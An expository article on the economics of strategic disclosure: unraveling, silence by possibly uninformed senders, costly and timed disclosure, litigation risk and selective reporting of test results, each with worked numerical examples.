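# Strategic timing of disclosure and the informativeness of unverifiable self-reports

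## Senders, receivers and what silence reveals

Strategic disclosure, a subject within game theory and information economics, deals with situations in which one party knows something that another would like to know, and can choose whether to reveal it, when, and with what proof. For example, a company sees its results before its investors do, and a doctor knows better than a new patient how many patients have sued him. Economists call the party with the private information the *sender*, and the party who forms a belief and acts on it the *receiver*. The sender's *type* is whatever it privately knows about the world or itself, such as whether its product is good or its order book is full. A *self-report* is a statement by a sender about its own properties, conduct or aims.

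The theory grew out of a problem in markets where buyers cannot tell good products from bad. Every product then sells at the same price, so sellers of bad products benefit from keeping quiet. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked what changes when sellers can back up their statements, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modeled essentially the same argument as a game. Both concluded that, under certain conditions, sellers can no longer hide bad quality by keeping quiet. Much of the later theory examines what happens when one of those conditions fails.

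### A seller with a certificate

In a simple example, a seller owns a product whose value to any buyer lies between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. She knows the value and holds a certificate that states it, but buyers do not know it. Because buyers compete with one another, the price equals the value they expect given their evidence, which is 50 if they have no evidence at all. The seller wants the highest price she can get, and her only decision is whether to show the certificate.

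Buyers revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They multiply their prior odds by the probability that a good seller would send the message, divided by the probability that a bad seller would. Suppose a buyer only cares whether the product is worth more than 50, so that the odds start at one to one, and the seller says "this is a good one" without proof. If every good seller would say so and half of the bad ones would too, the ratio is two. The odds become two to one, and the buyer's belief that the product is good rises from 50% to 67%. If all the bad sellers would say it as well, the ratio is one and the belief stays at 50%, which makes the message what Milgrom calls a neutral signal.

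The *informativeness* of a message, a date or a silence is how much it reduces the receiver's uncertainty about the sender's type. A convenient measure here is how often the buyer guesses wrong. With no message, he is wrong half the time. If all the good sellers and half of the bad ones make the claim, three sellers in four make it, and a buyer who believes them is wrong one time in three. He is never wrong about the sellers who do not make it, so his overall error rate falls from 50% to 25%. If every seller makes the claim, his error rate stays at 50%, regardless of how they phrase it.

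If speaking raises the buyer's opinion of a seller, silence must lower it, because the buyer's possible final beliefs, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to his initial belief. In the example, he ends up at 67% three quarters of the time and at zero one quarter of the time, which averages to the 50% he started with.

How many bad sellers would make the claim depends on what they expect buyers to conclude. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies and beliefs in which no type of sender gains by acting differently and the receiver's beliefs follow from those strategies by Bayes' rule. This definition allows some odd cases. For example, the buyer resolves to ignore everything the seller shows him, and the seller, knowing this, shows him nothing. Neither can do better given what the other does, but a buyer with a precise certificate in front of him would hardly ignore it. Milgrom therefore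 also requires the buyer to form a sensible belief after any report the seller could make, including reports she never makes in practice.

### What the receiver can check, and when

The certificate is *verifiable evidence*, meaning the seller can withhold it but cannot falsify it, because the buyer can check it as soon as the seller shows it. The unraveling result described below concerns this kind of evidence.

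Other claims can be tested, but only later. If a seller says a machine will still run in two years, the buyer will find out whether that is true, possibly after he has paid. What he can infer in the meantime depends on how much he learns before he must decide and on what the seller stands to lose if the claim is false. The date of the claim then matters too. Kolb and Zhou (2026), in *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*, describe a model by Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin in which a sender who starts the flow of public information early signals confidence but faces scrutiny for longer.

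Other claims can never be checked. Grossman's example is a doctor who tells a patient "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which no third party could confirm or refute because "best" has not been defined. Economists call such a statement *cheap talk* when making it also requires no sacrifice and binds nobody. Cheap talk can still be informative if the sender wants roughly what the receiver wants, because the sender then has less reason to mislead. Self-reports fall into all of these categories. A doctor's class standing is on record, his patients will discover in time whether his treatment works, and they mostly have to take his sincerity on trust.

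Evidence and later tests are less distinct than they seem. In Grossman's own model, the buyer checks the claim after the sale, for example by weighing a diamond at home. A written guarantee with a right of return makes this as good as checking at once, because a seller who overstated the weight would have to take the diamond back. The distinction depends on whether the receiver bears the loss if the claim turns out to be false.

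### Unraveling

Suppose buyers would pay 50 for a product without a certificate, because 50 is the average value. Then every seller whose product is worth more than 50 shows her certificate. The remaining products are worth between 0 and 50, with an average of 25, and buyers who realise this will pay only 25. Sellers whose products are worth between 25 and 50 then show their certificates too. The price of a product without a certificate drops to 12.5, then to 6.25, and keeps falling toward zero. This process is called *unraveling*. Receivers read silence as the worst possible news, so every informed sender with checkable evidence discloses it.

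These rounds need not happen in real time, since buyers and sellers can run through them in their heads. A shorter way to reach the result is with algebra. Sellers disclose if their product's value is above a *disclosure threshold*, T, and stay silent if it is below. Silent products are then worth T/2 on average. A seller at the threshold must be indifferent between showing her certificate, which earns her T, and staying silent, which earns her T/2. This requires T = T/2, which is true only when T is zero.

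Vagueness does not help the seller either, because buyers assume the lowest value consistent with what he says. Grossman imagines a seller whose boxes hold from 0 to 100 apples and who may label them as loosely as he likes, as long as the labels are true. A box marked "at least six apples" contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven.

Milgrom's proof takes a different route and better shows why the result is so strong. Any seller can always reveal everything, so in equilibrium no seller receives less than her product is worth. But buyers' beliefs must be correct on average, so sellers as a group cannot receive more than their products are worth. If nobody is underpaid and the total is right, nobody is overpaid, so every price equals the product's true value. The buyer therefore loses nothing from the seller's freedom to keep quiet. Milgrom calls the buyer's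 attitude "extreme skepticism".

Grossman thought the case of a single seller was the remarkable one, because good sellers obviously want to stand out when many compete. His monopolist discloses even a poor product, despite having no rivals, no repeat customers and no reputation to protect. Buyers can work out what silence means from the seller's motives, without any experience of how silent sellers have turned out in the past. If that is right, a law that compels sellers to disclose adds nothing to a law against lying.

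That is a strong conclusion, and it rests on strong assumptions:

- The receiver knows that the sender is informed. Otherwise a silent seller may simply have nothing to show.
- Disclosure is free. A seller who must pay 10 to show a certificate for a product worth 8 will not bother.
- The evidence is checkable. If anyone could print a certificate, every certificate would read 100 and buyers would go back to paying 50.
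- Receivers draw the right inference from silence. If they went on paying 50 for products without a certificate, every seller below 50 would stay silent and collect 50 for goods worth 25 on average. Laboratory experiments with people give reason to doubt this assumption.

The set-up also assumes that the sender always wants the receiver to think as well of her as possible and cares only about the current price. But Smith points out in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, part of a Stanford course, that managers often volunteer bad news, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or want a reputation for being forthcoming.

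A seller who cannot prove quality can sometimes offer a warranty instead. Grossman considers a car whose build quality nobody can describe or inspect at a reasonable cost, though anyone can see whether it breaks down. Suppose the car is worth 100 to the buyer if it runs and 20 if it fails. A full warranty pays him 80 if it breaks down, so he gets 100 either way and does not need to know the quality. The maker of a reliable car pays out less often and keeps more of the price. If a seller offers less than full cover, a risk-averse buyer can infer that she expects to earn more this way than with full cover, and that the extra would come at his expense, so he does not buy. Grossman assumes that the buyer cannot affect the chance of a breakdown, which is probably unrealistic for cars.

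### A seller who may know nothing

Dropping the assumption that the sender is informed has turned out to be more fruitful than dropping any other. Milgrom noticed the assumption himself. His model implies that the buyer can verify both the seller's data and the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested making the amount of data random and unverifiable, but did not pursue the idea further.

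Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, started from the puzzle of why managers are reluctant to publish their forecasts of annual earnings. Releasing a forecast would move the share price, but it would not change the earnings themselves or help competitors. The explanation associated with Dye, and with Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, is that investors who hear nothing cannot tell whether the manager is hiding bad news or has no news.

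In the running example, let the seller hold a certificate, and know the value, only with probability p. Otherwise she knows no more than the buyer and has no way to prove that she knows nothing. A silent seller is now one of two people. With probability 1−p she is ignorant, and her product is worth 50 on average. With probability p × T/100 she is informed but below the threshold, and her product is worth T/2 on average. The price of silence is the weighted average of the two, and the seller at the threshold must again be indifferent:

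T = [(1−p) × 50 + p × (T/100) × (T/2)] / [(1−p) + p × (T/100)]

Writing t for T/100 and multiplying out gives p·t² + 2(1−p)·t − (1−p) = 0. The positive solution is

T = 100 × √(1−p) / (1 + √(1−p)).

With these values equally likely, the share of sellers who stay silent comes to exactly √(1−p).

| Chance that the seller is informed (p) | Threshold, and price of silence | Share of sellers who are silent | Share of the silent who are hiding something |
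|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41.4 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 24.0 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 9.1 | 10% | 90% |

Silence now protects sellers with bad products. At p = 0.9, a seller whose product is worth 5 gets 24 by saying nothing, whereas full unraveling would have left her with 5. Her gain comes at the expense of sellers who really know nothing. Their products are worth 50 on average but also sell for 24, because buyers cannot tell these sellers from those hiding low values. Buyers do not lose on average, since the price they pay matches the average value of what they buy.

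The protection also fades slowly as ignorance becomes rarer. When only one seller in a hundred is ignorant, ten still stay silent, so each ignorant seller gives cover to about nine informed ones. Grossman's full-disclosure result is therefore a poor approximation even when an observer is almost sure that a sender holds the evidence.

Buyers still assume the worst about a silent seller, but they now have to allow for sellers who have nothing to hide. Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2010) prove in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* that the equilibrium price after silence is the lowest that any disclosure rule could produce. At p = 0.5, the equilibrium price is 41.4. It would be 41.9 if informed sellers stayed silent below 30, and 41.7 if they stayed silent below 50.

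How often senders disclose is a poor guide to how good they are. If the values in the example ran from 0 to 200, the threshold would double, but the share of silent sellers would not change. Smith proves that this share also stays the same for normally distributed values, whatever their mean and spread, and uses the result to dispute the claim that more profitable firms disclose more. If investors already know which firms are profitable, they expect better results from them, so those firms have reason to withhold middling results.

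Silence can also lower the price sharply without making the buyer much surer of the product's value. Before anything happens, the standard deviation of that value, a measure of how far off a buyer's estimate will typically be, is 28.9. At p = 0.9, silence cuts the price by more than half, from 50 to 24, but the standard deviation only falls to 24.7. A silent sender's later behaviour can reveal that she was withholding information. Jung and Kwon note that if investors learn of bad news from elsewhere, and the manager then produces information showing that things are less bad than they feared, it becomes clear that he had that information all along.

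### When disclosure costs money

Unraveling also stops if showing the evidence is costly. The standard references are Jovanovic's *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982) and a 1983 paper by Verrecchia. The cost may be an auditor's fee or the harm done when a competitor reads the document. Suppose again that every seller is informed, but that showing the certificate costs c. A seller at the threshold T is indifferent between disclosing, which yields T − c, and staying silent, which yields T/2, so T = 2c. If the cost is 10, sellers below 20 stay silent and receive 10. If the cost is 50 or more, nobody discloses.

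Buyers pay the right price on average whether or not sellers disclose, so sellers as a group gain nothing by paying to disclose. When disclosure costs 10, four in five sellers pay for it, and the average seller ends up with 42 instead of 50. Sellers would do better if they could all promise in advance to disclose nothing. Jovanovic concludes that a free market produces too much disclosure and that a government should, if anything, subsidise sales without it. He warns that this conclusion seems to depend on special features of his model, above all that nobody in it can lie.

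A seller may stay silent because disclosure is costly or because the seller has no information, and the two explanations justify different conclusions even when they lead to the same price. For example, buyers will pay 24 for a silent seller's product if disclosure costs 24, or if there is a one-in-ten chance that the seller knows nothing. With the disclosure cost, buyers can be certain that the product is worth less than 48, whereas with possible ignorance, about one silent seller's product in six is worth more than that. Smith suggests that cost is the more likely explanation when the sender clearly has the information, as when a firm blacks out passages in a contract it must file, and that ignorance is more likely when results arrive at unknown times, as in drug trials.

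## Theory: when to release evidence that can be checked

A seller with only one chance to show her certificate must either show it or hide it for good, but most senders can also wait. A drug company, for example, can publish a trial result this month or hold it until a competitor has published. Its silence in the meantime may also mean that it is saving a middling result for later. Economists have modeled this choice in several ways, all with evidence that cannot be forged. The models differ in what can happen while the sender waits and in whether they imply that an observer should hold a late disclosure against her.

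### Waiting for public news

Acharya and colleagues consider a manager who may or may not know her firm's value and who wants a high share price at every date. Public news about the industry will arrive and give partial information about that value.

If the news comes before the manager can say anything, it has little effect on how often firms disclose. In the example with values between 0 and 100 and a 50% chance that the manager is informed, the disclosure threshold is 41.4. Suppose the news lowers all values by 20, so that they lie between −20 and 80. The threshold also falls by 20, to 21.4, so the same firms disclose as before. A firm that would have been worth 45 is now worth 25 and still discloses, while one that would have been worth 30 is now worth 10 and still keeps quiet. An informed firm discloses 58.6% of the time either way. As in the static model, shifting or stretching the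 range of values does not change this frequency. A link between the news and the firm's value is therefore not enough to make disclosures cluster after bad news.

The result changes if the manager can disclose before the news as well as after it. Suppose the news will shift the range of possible firm values up or down by 20, with equal probability. An informed manager knows the firm's value, including the effect of the news, but unless that value is extreme she cannot tell whether the news will be good or bad. She cares equally about the price before and after the news. If no news were coming, she would disclose any value above 40.

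If the manager of a firm worth 45 discloses now, the price is 45 in both periods, for a total of 90. If she stays silent, the price before the news is 40.2. Bad news would lower the price of a silent firm to 21.4, so she would then show her evidence and get 45. Good news would raise it to 62.2, and she would stay silent. On average she gets 53.6 after the news, for a total of 93.8. She therefore waits, even though disclosing would raise her share price today.

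Economists call the chance to act later with better information a *real option*. Disclosure is irreversible, so a manager who discloses now gives up the chance that good news will lead the market to value the silent firm at more than it is worth. In the example, only firms worth more than 47.5 disclose before the news.

| Moment | Price of a silent firm | Informed firms that disclose |
|---|---|---|
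| Before the news | 40.2 | those worth more than 47.5 |
| Just after bad news | 21.4 | those worth between 21.4 and 47.5 |
| Just after good news | 62.2 | none |

Bad news thus sets off disclosures by 26% of informed firms, and good news sets off none. The values disclosed after bad news are all below 50, the value investors originally expected, so an outsider sees a burst of disappointing announcements. Yet each announcement raises the firm's price, because investors had feared worse. The asymmetry arises because an informed manager has probably disclosed already if the news is good, but probably not if it is bad, since her firm's own value was then probably low too.

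Some managers will regret disclosing early. A firm worth 55 that did so would have been priced at 62.2 after good news if it had stayed silent. Early disclosures by such firms also make the remaining silence less suspicious, since fewer of the silent firms are hiding something. In the fuller version of the model, managers learn their firm's value at random times, and those who learn it after good news face a higher threshold for disclosing. Good news therefore triggers no immediate disclosures and also slows later ones.

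The fuller version also predicts a silence before the news. A manager who waits can still disclose afterwards, so she loses only the higher price she would have had in the meantime. Suppose disclosure would raise her price by 15 until the news arrives, while silence gives her an even chance of being valued 7 higher for the 90 days after it. Waiting is worth 315 (half of 7 times 90), so disclosing now is better only if the news is more than 21 days away. As the date approaches, firms with better and better results gain by waiting. If there is no limit to how good the news could be, disclosures stop completely, which Acharya and colleagues call an "information blackout". An observer should therefore infer little from silence just before a scheduled announcement, because even firms with good results have a reason to keep quiet.

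The blackout occurs only if everyone knows when the news will come. If the news is equally likely to come at any moment, the threshold falls gradually as investors become surer that the manager is informed. The option to wait has no value if the news is unrelated to the firm's value or certain to reveal it exactly. Delay is greatest before news that is informative about the firm's value but does not fully reveal it.

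Public news may be false. In November 2022, a false statement that the drug company Eli Lilly would give its insulin away wiped an estimated 15 billion dollars off its market value. Libgober, Michaeli and Wiedman (2023), in *With a Grain of Salt*, use this case to motivate a model in which public news is either exactly right or pure noise. Suppose a rumour about a firm's value is right half the time, and the manager knows the true value half the time and can disclose it after the rumour appears. If the rumour puts the value at 20 and she says nothing, investors should raise the probability that it is right from 50% to 61%. If it puts the value at 80 and she says nothing, they should lower that probability to 39%, because an informed manager would have confirmed such a good rumour if it were true. If she has to decide whether to disclose before the rumour appears, a slightly better rumour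 can lower the price.

### Firms that learn at the same time

Disclosures may also cluster because firms acquire their information at the same time. Acharya and colleagues contrast their explanation with a 1995 model by Dye and Sridhar. In that model, one firm's information has no bearing on another firm's value, but if one firm is informed, the others probably are too. For example, a change in accounting rules might lead every firm in an industry to recalculate its liabilities in the same month, with each firm's result unrelated to the others'.

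When several firms disclose, investors conclude that the silent ones probably have results too. In the running example, suppose investors raise the probability they assign to a silent manager being informed from 50% to 90%. A silent firm's price then drops from 41.4 to 24, and firms worth between those amounts now disclose, even though the industry's prospects haven't changed.

The two explanations make different predictions about good news. If firms learn together, a wave of good announcements makes silence as suspicious as a wave of bad ones does, so both should trigger more disclosures. If firms are waiting for news about values, only bad news should trigger more disclosures. Acharya and colleagues cite field evidence that earnings warnings cluster within industries while good news does not, which favours their account. This evidence does not rule out that firms learn more when times are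 bad, which would also produce clusters of bad news even if no firm timed its disclosures.

### Two results, one of them published

In the models so far, a firm that discloses has nothing left to hide. *Not Only What But also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2012) studies a manager who can learn two pieces of evidence, such as sales figures for the domestic and the foreign market. In each of two periods, she has probability p of learning each figure she does not yet know, and she may publish any figure she has. Investors can check a published figure, but they cannot see when she learned it. If she publishes only one, they have to guess the other.

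Guttman and colleagues prove that the share price at the end of the second period is at least as high when a manager publishes her domestic figure later as when she publishes the same figure in the first period. This may be surprising, because a manager who publishes early seems less likely to be hiding something.

To see why in a simplified case, suppose the domestic figure is a strong 90. Strong domestic sales usually go with strong foreign sales, so investors think the foreign figure is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 100. In each period, the manager has a 50% chance of learning each figure. If she learns only one in the first period, she publishes it when it is above 45.

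- If she publishes the domestic figure in the first period, she has had two chances to learn the foreign one by the end of the second, so there is a 75% chance that she knows it. The static formula then puts the price of silence a third of the way up the range, and investors estimate the foreign figure at 66.7.
- If she publishes it only in the second period, she cannot have known the foreign figure in the first, because it would have been above 45 and she would have published it. She has had only one chance to learn it since then. The chance that she knows it is 50%, and investors estimate it at 70.7.

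Her earlier silence therefore counts in her favour, because it indicates that she had nothing worth showing in the first period and so is less likely to be withholding a disappointing foreign figure now.

In general, the foreign figure could have been low enough for her to hide in the first period, and late disclosure then has two opposing effects on investors' estimate of it. If she knew the figure in the first period, it must have been below the first-period threshold, which lowers the estimate. But late disclosure also makes it less likely that she knew the figure then, which raises the estimate. The second effect is larger because she publishes any foreign figure above investors' estimate in the second period. The only additional cases that late disclosure rules out are therefore figures above the first-period threshold but below the current estimate. These would have lowered the estimate,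 so ruling them out raises it.

The result assumes that investors do not know when she learned each figure, that when she learned it is unrelated to how good it is, and that she cannot prove she does not know the foreign figure. The proof covers equilibria in which the two figures are treated alike and a better figure leads to a higher price. Guttman and colleagues show that such an equilibrium exists when the figures are normally distributed and p is below 0.95, and that lateness is then a strict advantage only for sufficiently high figures. If domestic and foreign sales were unrelated, a strong domestic figure would not raise expectations of the foreign one, and the date would matter less or not at all. The date does not matter once both figures are out.

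Waiting also lets the manager hold back a decent domestic figure and publish only the foreign one if she later learns that it is excellent. Early disclosure is therefore worthwhile only if the price jumps as soon as she publishes, whereas in the static model a seller at the threshold gains nothing by disclosing. Managers who care more about today's price, perhaps because they are about to issue shares or expect a takeover, disclose sooner. The same is true in the model with public news, where a manager who cares little about prices after the news has less reason to wait for it.

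### When the truth itself changes

Old evidence can also mislead because the facts have changed. Kolb and Zhou model a state that switches at random between good and bad. For example, a factory may be clean or contaminated. Its owner, who wants outsiders to think it is clean now, will receive one inspection report, and outsiders cannot observe when she receives it. The report is accurate about the day of the inspection, but over time it becomes weaker evidence of the factory's current condition.

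Let λ₀ be the rate at which a contaminated factory becomes clean and λ₁ the rate at which a clean one becomes contaminated. If a report found contamination a years ago, the probability that the factory is clean today is

λ₀/(λ₀ + λ₁) × (1 − e^(−(λ₀ + λ₁)a)).

With both rates at 0.5 a year, this probability is 0.5 × (1 − e^(−a)). It is zero on the day of the report, 0.32 after one year and 0.43 after two, and it approaches 0.5. After a report that found no problem, the probability that the factory is clean falls from 1 to 0.68 after one year and 0.57 after two. Old bad evidence is therefore much less damaging than fresh bad evidence, provided the owner can prove it is old.

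A *timestamp*, a checkable record of when a piece of evidence was produced, provides that proof. Audit reports and medical tests usually have one, while a photograph or a sales figure may not. Kolb and Zhou find that with timestamps there is only one equilibrium, in which the owner shows a good report immediately. Waiting would leave outsiders with a lower opinion in the meantime and would not make the report look any newer when she showed it.

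She shows a bad report only after a delay. Suppose outsiders initially consider both states equally likely and the report arrives at a rate of 0.5 a year. While she stays silent, their belief that the factory is clean falls from 0.5 to 0.41 and stays there, because she would have shown a good report. She shows a bad report when it is about 1.76 years old, because a bad report of that age also leaves their belief at 0.41. There is only one report, so nobody suspects her of hiding another, and belief then climbs back toward 0.5 instead of remaining at 0.41. The timing does not depend on how patient she is.

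#### Evidence without a date

Without timestamps, the owner can pass off an old report as new. If outsiders believed that she always showed good reports immediately, they would treat any good report as fresh, so she could wait a little and still have hers treated as if it had just arrived.

Suppose outsiders already believe the factory is clean with probability 0.9, and the owner discounts the future at 10% a year. While she waits, belief is 0.9 instead of 1, so she loses 0.1 per year of delay. But when she does release the report, it will seem newer than it is. Belief after a fresh good report starts to fall at 0.5 a year, so delay raises later belief by 0.5 per year of delay. This advantage fades at a rate of 1.1 a year, the sum of the two switching rates and her discount rate, so its total value is 0.5/1.1, or about 0.45. That is more than the 0.1 she loses, so she does better by waiting.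 At these rates, the same is true whenever the initial belief is above 0.55. Senders who already have a good reputation therefore stockpile good evidence, because they lose little by waiting.

Kolb and Zhou find that when contamination is permanent and the initial belief is high enough, the owner at first shows nothing. She then begins to release good reports at random, and later shows any good report as soon as she gets it. The middle phase has to be gradual. If every owner with a good report released it on 1 March, outsiders would assume that those reports were of mixed ages but that one released on 2 March was new, so every owner would prefer to wait the extra day. With gradual release, the stock of old reports runs down and a disclosed report is more likely to be recent, which compensates the owners who are still waiting.

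Bad reports are harder to release when they are undated. If owners always released them at once, outsiders would treat each one as fresh and conclude that the factory was contaminated, so an owner would do better to hide hers. For impatient owners, Kolb and Zhou construct an equilibrium in which bad reports come out in bursts at regular intervals. Hidden reports age between bursts, so outsiders can assume that a report released in a burst is, on average, older than one released at once. The gaps between bursts are longer when owners are more impatient. If outsiders instead treat any unexpected bad report as fresh, sufficiently impatient owners never release one.

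These results are less firm than those for dated evidence, because there are several equilibria. In one of them, owners release good reports in the order they received them, which in effect reveals the date of each. The model also allows only one report, and Kolb and Zhou extend it only partly to several. They show that if the state never changed, owners would release good evidence immediately and never release bad evidence, with or without timestamps.

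Timestamps help receivers by showing how old the evidence is and by leading the sender to release it sooner. But they make no difference to the sender on average, because receivers' beliefs are right on average under any disclosure rule. A sender who does not yet know what her evidence will show therefore has no reason to pay for a timestamp.

### Disclose now or never

In *Disclosing a Random Walk*, Kremer, Schreiber and Skrzypacz (2024) also study a firm whose value changes, moving up or down at random each period, but the manager cannot disclose old evidence. Each period, with some probability, she learns the current value and can prove it during that period. This restriction suits firms that must report important information promptly, as American securities law requires, because a manager who disclosed late would prove that she had broken the rule.

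Under this restriction, managers disclose more than they would in the static model, including some values that lower the share price. For example, a firm's value might hardly change from one year to the next, with a 50% chance each year that the manager has proof of it. If every manager used the static rule in the first year, the share price of a silent firm would be 41.4. A manager whose firm is worth exactly 41.4 would neither gain nor lose this year by disclosing. But if she stays silent, she has a 50% chance of having no proof next year either, and after two years of silence the price would be about 33. With new proof, she would get 41.4 again. Her average price next year is therefore about 37 if she stays silent now, compared with 41.4 if she discloses. She strictly prefers to disclose, and so does a manager whose firm is worth slightly less, so the threshold for disclosure is below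 the share price of a silent firm.

Changes in the firm's value strengthen this effect. The longer the firm is silent, the wider the range of values it might have, and the more reason investors have to suspect that the manager is hiding a very low one. Disclosure resets their uncertainty. The manager in this model is risk-neutral, and she accepts a lower price today to avoid a larger loss from investors' suspicion later.

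Short-sightedness therefore has opposite effects in the two models. Guttman and colleagues find that managers who care mostly about the current price disclose sooner, because they put little value on the option to wait. In Kremer and colleagues' model, such managers disclose less in the first of two periods, because disclosure is an investment in later prices. Which prediction applies depends on whether a manager who stays silent today can still use the same evidence tomorrow. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on this condition. If managers could disclose outdated values in the second period, they might again hide everything below the price of silence in the first.

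### When hiding bad news can end in court

Silence need not be a bad sign if concealment is punished. In 2012 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay 3 billion dollars and plead guilty after withholding information about the heart risks of its diabetes drug Avandia. In *No news is good news*, Marinovic and Varas (2016) model managers who face such *litigation risk*. The manager always knows whether her firm is sound or damaged. Proving that it is sound costs money, while admitting damage is free. If she hides damage and outsiders discover it independently, she may have to pay a fine.

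If investors expected every manager of a damaged firm to admit the damage immediately, they would take silence as proof that a firm was sound. A manager with bad news would then be tempted to stay silent. In equilibrium, managers therefore admit damage only some of the time.

Suppose a sound firm is worth 1, a damaged one is worth nothing, and proving soundness is too expensive. Damage is permanent and occurs at a rate of 0.2 a year. Outsiders discover it at a rate of 0.3 a year, and the expected fine on discovery is 2.5. Each year a manager hides damage, she gains the share price but faces 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 in expected fines, so she keeps quiet while the price is above 0.75. The price of a silent firm starts at 1 and falls as investors allow for undisclosed damage. It stops falling at 0.75, because managers of damaged firms then start to come forward at a rate of 0.5 a year, just enough to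 keep three quarters of the silent firms sound. Without the fine, no manager would volunteer bad news, and the price would fall toward 0.33.

The threat of litigation thus makes silence more valuable for sound firms too, so fewer of them pay to prove they are sound. Marinovic and Varas find that managers rely on silence when their firm is moderately undervalued and pay for proof only when it is severely undervalued. Stricter liability can therefore reduce the number of good announcements while leaving investors better informed. If good news is expensive to prove, for example because disclosing it would help competitors, harsher penalties may even be an efficient way to inform the market.

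Marinovic and Varas predict that if the firm's income ends on a known date, such as when a patent expires, managers will put off bad news and release it in a cluster shortly before that date. The further away the date is, the more slowly the bad news emerges. Similar clusters follow bad public news, but a deadline can produce one without any outside announcement.

### Is lateness a bad sign?

Suppose a company obtains a test result in March and publishes it in November. The models differ on what the delay implies, mainly because they differ on what investors still don't know once the result is out.

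If the result fully settles what the company is worth, as in the model by Acharya and colleagues, the delay does not affect the price. Investors may learn that the manager was waiting for other news, but they no longer need to guess what she knows. The date is informative only if something remains uncertain after the disclosure. In the model by Guttman and colleagues, the remaining uncertainty is about a second result. Investors there read a late disclosure favourably because they think the manager has probably only just learned the first result. A document visibly dated March rules out this explanation, so the favourable reading probably does not carry over.

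If the facts may have changed since March, investors have to judge what a March result means for November. According to Kolb and Zhou, when the date can be verified, an eight-month-old failure is less damaging than a new one and an eight-month-old success is less favorable. A sender should therefore show a success at once, so they expect dated failures to come out late but not dated successes. Without a date, investors cannot tell old results from new ones and have to judge a result by how much old evidence they think senders are holding.

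If the law required the company to report the result promptly, a March date proves that it concealed the result. Investors may then have to subtract a fine from what they would pay for the firm, even if the result itself is harmless.

Late disclosure also differs from continued silence. In most of these models, a silent firm's share price drifts down as investors increasingly doubt that the manager has learned nothing. With litigation risk, the price can hold steady because other firms' bad news keeps coming out. A manager who finally discloses stops any downward drift, and investors may think better of her than of one who is still silent. To judge a delay, an observer therefore needs to know when the sender obtained the evidence, whether the facts could have changed since, and what other evidence she may still hold.

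## Theory: which evidence to show and which to leave out

A company that has tested its product ten times can publish all ten results or only the best one. In *selective disclosure*, a sender shows some of her evidence and withholds the rest. Every result she publishes may be accurate, so the receiver can be misled even if he checks them all. He also has to estimate what she left out, which is much easier if he knows how many results she has.

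### Showing successes and hiding failures

Shin (2003), in *Disclosures and Asset Returns*, modeled a market where investors get their news from managers who cannot lie but who care how investors react. According to Duke University's lecture slides on the model, *Modeling skepticism* (2025), in equilibrium the manager publishes every success and no failures, and investors take this into account.

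For example, a firm has ten projects, each with an even chance of success. The manager has an 80% chance of knowing how each project turned out, and she can prove any outcome she knows. She mentions only the projects she knows succeeded, which on average are 40% of the total. Another 40% are failures she hides. She does not know the outcome of the remaining 20%, half of which will succeed. A project she does not mention therefore has a one-in-six chance of success.

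If she announces four successes, investors should expect five in total, because they should expect one more among the other six projects. An investor who assumed that she had heard nothing about those six would expect seven. She announces four successes on average, so this announcement leaves investors' original estimate unchanged. Each further success she announces raises their estimate by five sixths, because they already gave that project a one-in-six chance of success.

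Shin predicts that share returns vary more after a poor announcement than after a good one. In the example, an announcement of eight successes leaves two projects in doubt, and the standard deviation of the final total is 0.5. After an announcement of one success, nine projects are in doubt and the standard deviation is 1.1.

Investors in this example know that there are ten projects. Without that number, they couldn't tell whether the same announcement was good or bad news. Suppose good products pass a test 80% of the time and bad ones 40% of the time, and a seller shows three passes and hides any failures. If she ran three tests, the odds that her product is good rise eightfold. Each hidden failure divides those odds by three, so if she ran five tests, the odds end up slightly lower than they started. If she ran ten, they fall by a factor of about 273.

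### The best of many tests

When tests yield scores, a seller can take several and publish only the highest. Suppose a product's true quality is 70 points and each test has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 4 points. A single test averages 70. The highest of ten scores averages about 76, which is 1.54 standard deviations too high, and the highest of 27 averages about 78, which is 2.0 standard deviations too high.

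A buyer who knows the number of tests can subtract the expected excess. The table shows the amount to subtract and the typical error that remains, both in standard deviations of the noise.

| Number of tests | Average excess of the best score | Typical error after correction | Typical error if he sees every score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

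If test noise is normally distributed, a corrected best of ten is a better guide to quality than one honestly reported test, because the highest of ten normal draws varies less than a single draw. The buyer still loses the information in the nine scores he never sees. Both the correction and the precision depend on the shape of the noise. With exponential noise, which has a long upper tail, the best of ten overstates quality by 1.93 standard deviations on average and is less precise than a single test, even after correction.

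Now suppose half of all sellers run one test, the other half run 27, and the buyer cannot tell them apart. If he has no other information about quality, he should subtract the average excess of 4 points. He will then be right on average, but he will undervalue products tested once by 4 points and overvalue those tested 27 times by 4 points. His typical error rises to about 1.3 standard deviations, so he would learn more if every seller ran one test and reported it.

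Sellers who can secretly choose how many tests to run also have a reason to run too many. If each test costs a seller what 0.2 points of score are worth to her, she will plan ten, because the tenth raises her expected best score by 0.22 points and the eleventh by only 0.19. Buyers who understand this subtract 6.2 points from every score, so sellers gain nothing from paying for ten tests, but a seller who ran only one would face the same deduction.

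### When a promise to reward honesty adds nothing

*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2016) identifies conditions under which a receiver gains nothing by promising in advance to treat senders well if they admit to bad results.

In their example, a professor negotiates her salary with a dean, who wants to pay her exactly what she is worth. Half of all professors have no evidence and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have an acceptance letter from a journal and are worth 90, and a quarter have a rejection letter and are worth 30. Professors with an acceptance show it and get 90. Those with a rejection hide it, so the dean pays 50 to anyone who shows nothing.

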